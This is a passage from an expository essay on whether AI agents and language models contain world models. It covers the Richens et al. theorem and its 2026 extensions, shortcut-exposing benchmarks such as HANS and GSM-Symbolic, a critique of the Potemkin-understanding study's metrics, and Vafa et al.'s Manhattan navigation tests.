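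Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement. An observer decides which joint states of agent and environment count as good, and the agent is a good regulator if there is some set of starting states from which the pair stays in good states forever. They prove that the observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors respond. But the beliefs depend on choices the observer makes, and the model may be trivial, which is how the theorem accommodates simple robots that do their jobs with apparently no model. They connect their approach to Dennett's intentional stance, which also leaves open what is inside the agent.

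### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned the rules of its environment accurately enough for an outsider to reconstruct them from the agent's choices.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always has at least two actions available. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice when the history and goal are the same. A world model here is an estimate of all the transition probabilities, like the transition model of the taxi town but with probabilities added.

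The goals are instructions such as "be at Station next" or "get to Church eventually, then to Bridge". A goal can be a sequence of steps or several sequences joined by "or", and its depth *n* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent to depth *n* if, for each goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, its chance is at least 90% of the best possible.

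For example, suppose there is a level crossing on the street between Market and Station. A taxi driving south from Market gets through with probability *p* and otherwise has to turn back. A questioner wants to extract *p* from the agent by giving it goals and watching its first move. She lets it choose between two tasks, each of which requires ten attempts at the crossing. The agent succeeds at one task if it gets through at most *r* times, and at the other if it gets through more than *r* times. Each task prescribes a different first move, so the agent's first move reveals its choice.

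Suppose that *p* is 0.7. The chance of getting through at most six times in ten is 35%, so for *r* = 6 a perfect agent chooses "more than six". The chance of getting through at most seven times is 62%, so for *r* = 7 it switches to "at most seven". If the questioner tries every *r* from 0 to 10 and sees the switch at seven, she can conclude that *p* lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range. A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate, because it may choose the worse task when the two have similar chances of success. With δ = 0.5, the switch could come at six, seven or eight.

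Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *p̂* obtained in this way satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50, the error is at most about 0.11. At *n* = 500, it is at most about 0.03. Even for an agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect one (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.10 if the agent maintains that performance up to depth 500. The bound is less informative for rare events. If *p* is 0.01, the bound for δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50 is about 0.02, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still stay within the bound.

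Agents that look only one step ahead are exempt. Suppose the only goal is to be at Station on the next move, and the taxi is at Market. Driving south is the right choice whether the crossing is open nine times in ten or one time in ten, since no other move could work. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. A second theorem in the same paper shows that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the size of the probabilities. Producing one token at a time does not by itself exempt a language model, because every agent in the theorem also produces one action at a time. The exemption depends on whether the agent can achieve goals that take many steps.

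The result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, though. The goals used in the proof set no time limit on returning to Market for another attempt, so they require little skill at getting around. They mainly test whether the agent can bet sensibly on the crossing, and an agent that bets well on *p* for every value of *r* obviously has information about *p*. The proof requires competence on only *n* such goals. It is valuable because it shows that broad competence includes these bets, so nobody can build a fully general agent without the work of learning how the world behaves.

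Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged environment. Suppose that a warning light and a lowered barrier always appear together at the level crossing. To plan journeys, the agent needs to know how often the pair appears, but not which one triggers the other. If an engineer disconnects the light, only an agent that knows which triggers which can work out whether the barrier will still come down.

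### Replies from 2026

Real systems break several of these assumptions. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, and they rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to environments that they only partly observe. For agents that act randomly, the theorem requires δ < 0.5, and a questioner gets a worse estimate from them. Cifuentes also shows that competence on goals with two alternatives is enough, which removes most of the goals that the original theorem required.

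The requirement that an agent be competent on every goal is harder to defend. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers imperfect agents that choose their actions from the current state and goal alone. It proves that, for any δ below 1, such an agent will fall short of the required performance on some goal if the goals are allowed to become deep enough. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which applies up to a fixed depth, but it means that assuming ever greater depth can't sharpen the estimate indefinitely.

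Lu and colleagues therefore assess agents one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent does well on the goals for the level crossing, its implied estimate for the crossing must be accurate, however badly it does elsewhere. With *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50, their bound on the error is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 before. However, their procedure requires knowing the true probability, so it can certify what an agent knows about a familiar environment but cannot discover the rules of an unfamiliar one.

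### Information in the choices and structure inside

Even if all the assumptions hold and a questioner recovers the probability for the level crossing, it doesn't follow that the agent has a world model in the sense of an internal structure that it uses to produce its outputs. The questioner would get the same answer from a table with eleven lines, one for each value of *r*, that lists "more than" for 0 to 6 and "at most" for 7 to 10. No line contains the number 0.7, and the table cannot compute the chance of getting through twice in a row, although anyone who had extracted *p* from it could.

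Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule that takes it from histories and goals to actions, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also conclude that a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model in its activations, because the activations determine the policy. That doesn't seem to follow. The network needs only one of the eleven lines to answer one question, so the activations from that run may contain only a single comparison. The estimate of *p* appears when someone combines the answers from many runs, and the information behind those answers could be scattered through the weights.

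According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent can store a separate entry for every goal. An agent that handles a very wide range of goals has to reuse some of what it stores, and storing *p* once is an efficient way to do that. This makes a compact and very general agent more likely to have a real transition model, but nobody has proved that every compact solution has one.

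The theorem shows more than the good regulator results do. An observer with enough freedom can assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts completely at random. But Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities, which a random agent's choices would not reveal. So if a system meets their conditions, we know it has learned something true about its world, though we don't know what form that knowledge takes.

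### From failure to the absence of a model

The theorem shows that an agent with general competence has a world model, so an agent without one must lack general competence. It would be a fallacy to infer from the theorem that an agent with patchy abilities has no world model, since an agent can lack general competence whether or not it has one.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. However much training an agent received, it failed completely at some goals. For such an agent δ is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices with a low average error, as long as its average performance on deep goals was good. The environment was tiny, but the result shows that an agent can fail completely at some tasks and still have accurate information about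 the world.

The best-known statement of the opposite view is in Mitchell and Krakauer's *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), which lists the brittleness of AI systems, meaning their unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, among the "key indicators of their lack of understanding". Mitchell and Krakauer are describing what AI researchers generally agreed on, before language models, about systems that recognise faces or translate text. They present the question as disputed for language models and cite a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense.

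They also set a high standard for understanding. They say that human understanding rests on concepts, which are compressed mental models that include causes. A brittle system might keep track of where the taxi is without having a causal model of the town.

A failure can be evidence that a network lacks a model without proving it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often networks with a model fail for other reasons. Suppose we think a network is as likely as not to have a model of the town. Suppose also that networks without one would fail an unusual question 90% of the time, and networks with one would fail it 30% of the time. A failure then raises the probability that there is no model from 50% to 75%. If networks with a model would fail 60% of the time, the same failure raises it only to 60%.

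One explanation for shallow competence is that the model is partial. The network may have the right entry for every street except the one south from Market. It will then misplace the taxi after any journey that uses that street, however the tester words the question, but do well on other journeys. Lu and colleagues argue that capable agents normally have partial models, and that this often does no harm, because an agent can be completely wrong about parts of its environment that its successful plans never touch. Their results do support a local version of the inference from failure. Where an agent fails the goals that isolate a transition, any model an outsider reconstructs from its behaviour must get something wrong.

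A network can also have a model and not use it. Richens and colleagues allow that an agent might have a good model of its environment and still fail because of errors in planning. A network might also follow a common pattern instead of using its model. Given "start at Church, east, south, north", it might answer "Station" because journeys that begin "east, south" so often end there, even though another part of the network has correctly placed the taxi at Market. A tester could ask for the junction after each move and see whether the final answer improves. But an improvement wouldn't establish that the network had already represented the correct position, because writing down each junction may help it work out the next.

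A network may also track the world correctly but fail because of the form of the task. Suppose the tester asks for the number of letters in the name of the junction where the taxi ends up. The network correctly tracks the taxi to Station but answers "six" instead of seven, because it reads words as tokens and has poor information about spelling. The tester then mistakes a letter-counting error for an error in tracking the taxi.

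Like slips of the tongue, these cases show the difference between competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, what it does under particular conditions. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that a machine's strange errors may come from superficial constraints that mask its competence. He called for "species-fair" tests, which account for the different constraints on people and machines. The same principle keeps experimenters from concluding that an animal cannot solve a problem when it merely cannot see the display or work the lever.

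Block defines competence as idealised performance. A person eventually stops talking, but with unlimited memory and motivation she could perhaps go on forever. The Aunt Bubbles machine could not, because its stored conversations run out. Block notes that this comparison requires us to separate the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, which we cannot do from behaviour alone. So anyone who excuses a language model's mistake as a failure of performance needs to say which part of the network has the knowledge and what kept it from reaching the output.

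Brittleness is much stronger evidence that a system lacks a world model when the cause of its failures also explains its successes. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a system reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model from Google, did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they altered the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing. If BERT had only given some wrong answers, a partial or sometimes unused model might still have accounted for its right ones. But the word cues explained both the right and the wrong answers, so there was no longer any reason to credit BERT with a grasp of the arguments.

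## Behavioural tests that ask the unlikely question

Researchers found that BERT was relying on words like "not" by rewriting the questions so that those words no longer predicted the right answer. This is the usual way to expose a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test cases because of an accidental regularity and fails when someone removes it. The tester needs two sets of questions that require the same ability. The ability and the suspected shortcut give the same answers on the ordinary set but different answers on the altered set, so a system that relies on the shortcut should do much worse on the altered set.

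Psychologists used this design long before computers existed. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst published his tests of Hans, a Berlin horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong otherwise, because he stopped tapping in response to tiny, involuntary movements of the questioner's head.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, found an image classifier that used a similar shortcut. Many of the horse photographs in its training set had a source tag in one corner, and the classifier depended on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Training does not select for the intended ability over a shortcut when both lower the penalty equally.

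### Sentence pairs that defeat word matching

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied the design to sentence inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the standard training set, MNLI, the answer usually happens to be "yes" when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so a network that only matched words would be right on 89% of these examples.

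Their test set, HANS, includes pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the second sentence is in the first, but the first doesn't imply the second, because the doctor received the money. A system that keeps track of who paid whom would get this pair right. Half of the HANS pairs fit the word-matching rules and half break them. After training on MNLI, BERT got nearly all of the fitting pairs right and scored far below 50% on the others. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so a score well below that is better evidence of a shortcut, because it takes a consistent wrong rule to produce it.

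The ordinary score did not reveal this. In a 2020 follow-up study, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random details of the last stage of training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On sentence pairs that only swap the two people, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Later networks, pretrained on more text before training on MNLI, did better on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) traced the improvement to how well these networks generalised from the few training examples that break the rule. When such examples were scarce, they did as badly as networks without pretraining. So the same network could learn the shortcut or something better, depending on a small part of its training data. HANS is a poor test of current chatbots because their abilities don't come from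 MNLI, so they may not share its bias. HANS has also been public since 2019, so its sentences may be in the chatbots' training text.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

McCoy and colleagues could count the regularities in MNLI, but language models learn from too much text for anyone to do the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore took tasks that are common in text and changed a rule that nearly always holds there. For example, 35 + 26 is 61 in ordinary base ten. In base nine, where the second digit from the right counts nines, 5 + 6 makes one nine and two left over, so we write 2, carry 1, and get 62. Someone who knows how carrying works has to change only one number in the procedure, while someone who has only memorised sums has no procedure to adapt.

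The researchers built eleven pairs of tasks like this and gave them to GPT-4 and three other models. Across the tasks, the models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. A model might also fail because it ignored the instruction, so the researchers added simple checks that it was following the new rule, such as asking which number comes next in the new base.

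These results fit a mixture of mechanisms better than pure recitation, which would have produced almost no correct answers in base nine. People would also do worse in base nine, at least at first. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, citing the distinction between competence and performance, but expected people to recover given enough time. Models in 2023 had little opportunity to take more time. They could write out some steps if asked, but developers had not yet trained them to reason at length before answering.

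A related test keeps the rule the same but makes the correct answer unlikely. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Although the decoding procedure is the same for any text, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

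This gap could come from a real decoding procedure that sometimes makes mistakes, as well as from guesswork. If a system decodes each letter correctly 98% of the time, it will get a 30-letter message entirely right only about 55% of the time. Knowing which sentences are likely lets it correct mistakes in ordinary messages, as people do when reading bad handwriting, but also leads it to change improbable messages that it had decoded correctly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, do much better on tasks of this kind. Their accuracy and the length of their working still depend on how probable the output is.

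### School problems with the details changed

The best-known altered test uses GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 190. If he picks 37 on Friday instead, the total is 169, but the steps for solving the problem are the same.

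Most of the models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals. The size of the drop varied widely, and GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, lost only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers also stressed that scores varied from one set of versions to another. Some of that variation is unavoidable, because chance alone gives a model that solves 80% of such problems a standard error of four points on a set of 100. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) instead had people write roughly a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on these, but the leading models did hardly any worse.

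Irrelevant information lowered scores more, by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost more than 15 points. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, some models subtracted five and answered 185. A model that had represented the pile of kiwis and worked from that should not have subtracted them. However, school problems rarely mention a number that the solution does not need, and pupils learn to use every number. A model might track the kiwis correctly and still wrongly conclude that it should count only the normal-sized ones.

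Publishing these tests also makes their questions less unlikely, because developers can train on the altered problems or generate millions more from the templates. A later high score may then reflect either a general procedure or a larger stock of special cases. Dennett's city can likewise prepare for the visitor once it knows what the visitor will check.

### Why exams work on people

Altered questions are meant to catch a shortcut that the tester has already thought of. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) asks more broadly why anyone should trust a short exam, which covers only a tiny fraction of what could be asked about a concept. Short exams work on people, they argue, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku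 wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question is enough to reveal the mistake. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they could pass the exam and know much less than a person who passed it.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* starts with the set 𝒳 of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each string 1 if it is a valid definition or example and 0 if it is not. The one correct interpretation is *f\**, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have, right or wrong. A keystone is a smallest possible set of strings *S* such that *f\** is the only interpretation in F_h that agrees with *f\** on all of *S*. So a person who gets the keystone right has understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f\** on the keystone but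 not everywhere, and each string it gets wrong is a potemkin.

The paper's opening example is a four-line poem that must rhyme ABAB. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It was then given a poem whose first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", and asked to fill in the missing last word of the third line. It chose "soft", which doesn't rhyme with "out", when "about" would have worked.

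We can work through the definition with three strings and two imaginary people who have misunderstood ABAB.

| Interpretation | The standard definition | The poem with "soft" | The poem with "about" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (*f\**) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A person who thinks neighbouring lines rhyme | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A person who thinks only lines two and four must rhyme | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | not asked |

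If these are the only interpretations people have, the standard definition is a keystone by itself, because both of the people who are wrong about ABAB reject it. GPT-4o accepts it, so its poem is a potemkin. The person in the third row would make the same mistake, but no person in the table makes it after giving the right definition.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it recognised that they do not. This rules out the explanation that it lacked information about sounds, which would otherwise be plausible for a network that reads words as tokens. It also creates a problem for the definition, which requires an interpretation to give each string one value. GPT-4o offered the poem as an example of ABAB, but its other two answers imply that the poem is not one, so there may be no single *f* that describes what it does.

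Mancoridis and colleagues prove that a keystone is a valid test for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that benchmarks made for people are valid only if models misunderstand in ways that mirror human misunderstandings. That does not follow. Suppose a model took ABAB to describe the first word of each line. Even if no person had ever made this mistake, the model would reject the standard definition and fail the exam. A test breaks down only when a wrong interpretation still produces the right answers to the keystone. Only an experiment can settle whether models have such interpretations.

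### What the seven models got wrong

The experiment covered 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), nine ideas from game theory (such as the Nash equilibrium) and eleven psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 first defined each concept. The researchers marked the definitions themselves and accepted 211 of the 224 (94.2%).

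The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. In generation, they produced an instance under extra conditions, such as a literary example about friendship that contains dialogue and the word "gravity". In editing, they changed something so that it became an instance or stopped being one. In one example, only the word "man" remains in the first line of a haiku, and the model has to add exactly four syllables.

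Mancoridis and colleagues counted only concepts that a model had defined correctly, and reported a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version of the paper gives 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but its rates for the seven models average 0.55.) The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to make 1 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, because a model is very unlikely to produce a haiku or a game with a given equilibrium by chance, so 0.40 means that 40% of the answers were wrong.

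The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* complains that the doubling seems designed to make the numbers bigger, and gives a table with all three columns halved. The complaint is fair for classification, but the post is wrong to halve the generation and editing rates to about 20%. In game theory, for example, Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task, so its rate of 1.00, with a standard error of zero, should not be halved.

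The averages hide large differences between subjects. When generating examples, the models failed on average 71% of the time in game theory, 40% in literary techniques and only 16% in psychological biases. Some of the game theory tasks were demanding, such as inventing a table of payoffs for which one player chooses the first action with a probability of exactly 0.7 in equilibrium. Someone who understood the concept very well could still make a mistake in the algebra, and the researchers' program would mark the answer wrong just as if they had misunderstood the concept. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly describes performance in that subject.

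A single definition might be too easy a keystone, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated stricter ones, which required a model to classify up to four examples correctly as well. The share of the time a model would then answer ten further questions correctly rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with four examples. They call the gain modest, but if every question carried the same risk of error, earlier correct answers would not predict later ones, and we would expect no gain. The rise suggests that errors cluster, so that a model handles some concepts reliably and others badly. However, most concepts had only about ten examples, so some of the clustering could be luck.

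### The missing human test

The study's central claim is that models differ from people, but no people took the test. Doctoral students in economics wrote game theory examples, psychologists labelled posts and answers, and the researchers marked the literary tasks, but none of them had to define a concept and then use it under the conditions given to the models. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the concern that the tasks are too hard by printing selected failures that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. Those examples show that some of the errors are strange, but not how many.

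The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions for an exam without being able to apply them, and that the paper offers no way to prove that a given set of questions is a keystone. Under the paper's definition, a set of questions is a keystone only if nobody who misunderstands the concept can answer them all correctly. If some people can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but not recognise one, that definition is not a keystone, and the models' errors about the concept are not potemkins. The post's author still thinks the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better.

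A comparison with people matters most for psychological biases. Models had to decide whether people posting in the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed a particular bias. Three psychologists labelled each case, and their majority view counted as the correct answer. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a worried boyfriend is showing "naive cynicism". A competent psychologist who differed from the majority in 15% of cases would have a potemkin rate of 0.30 on this task.

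The classification results fit the suspicion that some of the labels are debatable. The models did best in game theory, where there is normally a provable answer. On average, they got 21% of the questions wrong there, compared with 27% in literary techniques and 35% in psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven built as a reasoning model, got 9% wrong in game theory but 41% in psychological biases. It seems unlikely that it understands the sunk cost fallacy so much less well than it understands mixed strategies.

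This omission is common, and adding a human group would not automatically solve the problem. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 human comparisons in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in how researchers carried them out. The right comparison for the Potemkin study would be with people who had just given a correct definition, tested under the same conditions and marked in the same way.

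### Models that disagree with themselves

A test that compares a model with itself needs no human group or outside labels. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for examples and counterexamples of each concept, 2,880 in all. In a separate conversation, they showed each model what it had produced and asked whether each item was an instance of the concept. The score was twice the share of mismatches, as it was for classification. The overall score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 (32%), while OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03 (1.5%).

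The paper concludes that the models' failures come from "deeper internal incoherence in concept representations". That may be true of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which contradicted themselves far more than the others, but it does not explain the main result. Qwen2-VL contradicted itself on only 6.5% of its examples but got 33% of the classification questions wrong, while GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its examples and got 26.5% wrong. If incoherence caused most of the errors, the least coherent models should have made more of them. Models like Qwen2-VL may have misunderstood some concepts consistently. They may also have avoided the hard cases by keeping to textbook examples when they could choose their own.

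The contradictions are also about behaviour. Producing a slant rhyme and judging one are different tasks, and a network could do them by different mechanisms, one of which works better. A contradiction between the two therefore does not show that the network contains two conflicting representations of slant rhyme, or any representation of it.

### The automated lower bound

The last part of the study is fully automated. It starts from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and produces a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades both versions without being told where they came from. It should accept the original answer and reject the altered one, and any other verdict counts as a potemkin. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, ranging from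 0.36 for Claude 3.5 to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0.

Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the true rate. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and they argue that either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. But the procedure misses a misunderstanding when the model accepts its own wrong answer.

But a disagreement does not tell us what went wrong. In the paper's own illustration, a model writes a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answers that they are third cousins, then grades this answer as incorrect. The answer is right, because third cousins have great-grandparents who were siblings. The model solved the problem it was supposed to have misunderstood, and its mistake was in the grading.

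Other disagreements may involve no misunderstanding of the concept. The model might write an ambiguous question or make an arithmetic mistake. The grading instructions require the reasoning to be completely correct too, so the model could reject a right answer because of a careless explanation. It might also fail to introduce a real error when asked to, in which case accepting the altered answer is correct. And if half of the answers are altered, a model that accepts every answer will disagree with the expected verdict half the time. It will receive a rate of 1, the same as for random guessing, even if all its original answers were perfect. Gemini 2.0's rate of 0.86 corresponds to disagreement in 43% of cases, not far below the 50% for a model that accepts everything.

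The doubling makes matters worse. Before it, the overall disagreement was about 31%. If every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, the model has misunderstood something in at least 31% of cases, but the doubled figure is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Let *g* be the share of cases that the model does not understand, and *e* the share of those in which it disagrees with the expected verdict. Under the same assumption, the observed disagreement is *d* = *ge*, so *g* = *d*/*e*. Doubling *d* gives the right value of *g* only if *e* is one half, as it would be if the model tossed a coin whenever it did not understand. If it is always wrong in those cases, *e* is 1 and *g* is 31%. The true share exceeds 62% only if the model gives the expected verdict in more than half of the cases it does not understand, which is possible but not shown by the procedure.

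So 0.62 is a lower bound only for another number on the same doubled scale. The label can mislead readers into thinking that models misunderstand at least 62% of the concepts on which they pass exam questions.

### Newer models

The study's tables stop at models from early 2025, so they give no rates for systems of late 2025 or 2026. The reasoning models in the tables provide mixed evidence about how those newer systems would perform. They contradicted themselves much less about their own examples than GPT-4o did, but in the automated procedure o3-mini disagreed with the expected verdict 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. The LessWrong post's author noticed this and could not explain it. Reasoning models may give fuller answers and grade them more strictly, and so find more to reject.

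*The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses 21 language models to test a related assumption, that models relate to concepts as people do. It sorts people's and models' responses to abstract words into categories and compares how often each category comes up for each word. The best models' responses correlated with people's at only about 0.33, compared with about 0.91 between groups of people. Larger and generally stronger models were not reliably closer to people. If this difference extends to mistakes, there is no reason to expect it to disappear as models improve. But the study measured associations, and someone can associate "justice" with unusual things without misunderstanding what justice is.

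Later writers have tended to repeat the Potemkin study's claim about people as a finding, though nobody has shown that it holds for the study's 32 concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, lists potemkins among the "signs of shallowness" and describes models failing to apply a definition in ways that no person able to state the definition would.

### From patterns of error to structure

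If a better study, with a human comparison group and undisputed labels, confirmed most of the result, it would be strong evidence against inferring a world model from good performance, at least when the task is to give a definition. Definitions of "haiku" are so common in text that a network could reproduce one from memory without any mechanism for counting syllables. Similarly, a language model can misdescribe how it does arithmetic. Examiners who treat a correct definition as proof of understanding are relying on the fact that people who can define a concept can usually apply it.

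The result would be much weaker evidence that the models had only memorised definitions. They succeeded in 60% of the generation and editing tasks, where guessing almost never works, and a model with only memorised definitions would have failed nearly all of them. Something in the networks therefore connects the definition to new cases some of the time. The success rates are compatible with either a bag of heuristics for each concept or a general procedure that a competing habit sometimes overrides.

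Testers can narrow down why a model fails by changing one condition at a time. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that models that had learned a fact in one direction often could not give it in the other. Across a large set of celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, models easily reverse such facts when the prompt supplies them. The problem therefore lies in how training stores facts. The first test alone would have wrongly suggested that the models could not grasp that if a woman is a man's mother, he is her son.

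Success on an altered test is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the shortcuts that the test was built to defeat. The shuttling taxi in the town of four junctions exposes a network that uses only the last five moves, but a network that uses the last six will answer correctly. A longer journey will expose that second network, but not one that uses the last ten. However many journeys the tester tries, some rule that keeps no record of the taxi's position will fit all of the answers. Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the Potemkin study, has taken a different approach in his work on navigation, checking whether a network's answers, taken together, could all have come from one map.

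## Behavioural tests for one consistent map or law

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, propose a test that does not require guessing a shortcut in advance. They describe a world as a finite set of states, with rules that fix which moves each state permits and where each move leads. This structure, called a deterministic finite automaton, can describe street maps, board games and simple logic puzzles. By their definition, a network trained on sequences of moves has recovered the world if, after every possible history, it accepts exactly the continuations the world permits. In most of their experiments, the network accepts a continuation if it gives each move in it a probability above 1%.

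Earlier researchers had checked one move at a time, counting how often the network's top prediction was a legal move. A network that got every next move right after every history would have recovered the world, but getting nearly all of them right shows much less. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

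### Both measures in the town of four junctions

Suppose the street between Market and Station is closed and taxis may not try to use it. Church then permits east and south, Bridge permits north and east, and Market and Station both permit only west. A single move therefore can't distinguish Market from Station, but the sequence "west, south" can, because it is possible from Market, by way of Church, and impossible from Station. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation distinguishes them. That continuation may have to be long.

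The compression measure compares two histories that lead to the same state. "Start at Church, east" and "start at Bridge, north, east" both end at Market, so the same continuations should be valid after each. If the network accepts "west, south" after the first history but rejects it after the second, it is treating one junction as two, and the pair scores 0.

A network that accepted every move after every journey would score perfectly on compression, so Vafa and colleagues also measure distinction, which compares histories that lead to different states. Suppose a network correctly rejects driving north from Station but wrongly accepts driving south from Market. Within two moves, it accepts "south" and "west, south" after journeys to Market but not after journeys to Station. Only "west, south" is a difference on the true map. The network's recall, the share of real differences that it reproduces,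 is therefore 1, and its precision, the share of its differences that are real, is ½. Its compression can still be perfect, because it makes the same mistake about Market however the taxi got there.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, the researchers used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start and a destination, then lists compass directions, one per street. Three networks learned from such sequences without seeing the map. One trained on 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another on 31 million such routes with simulated traffic, and the third on 91 million random routes.

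They gave good directions for new pairs of start and destination. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The networks did less well on the two new measures.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
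| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| True map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

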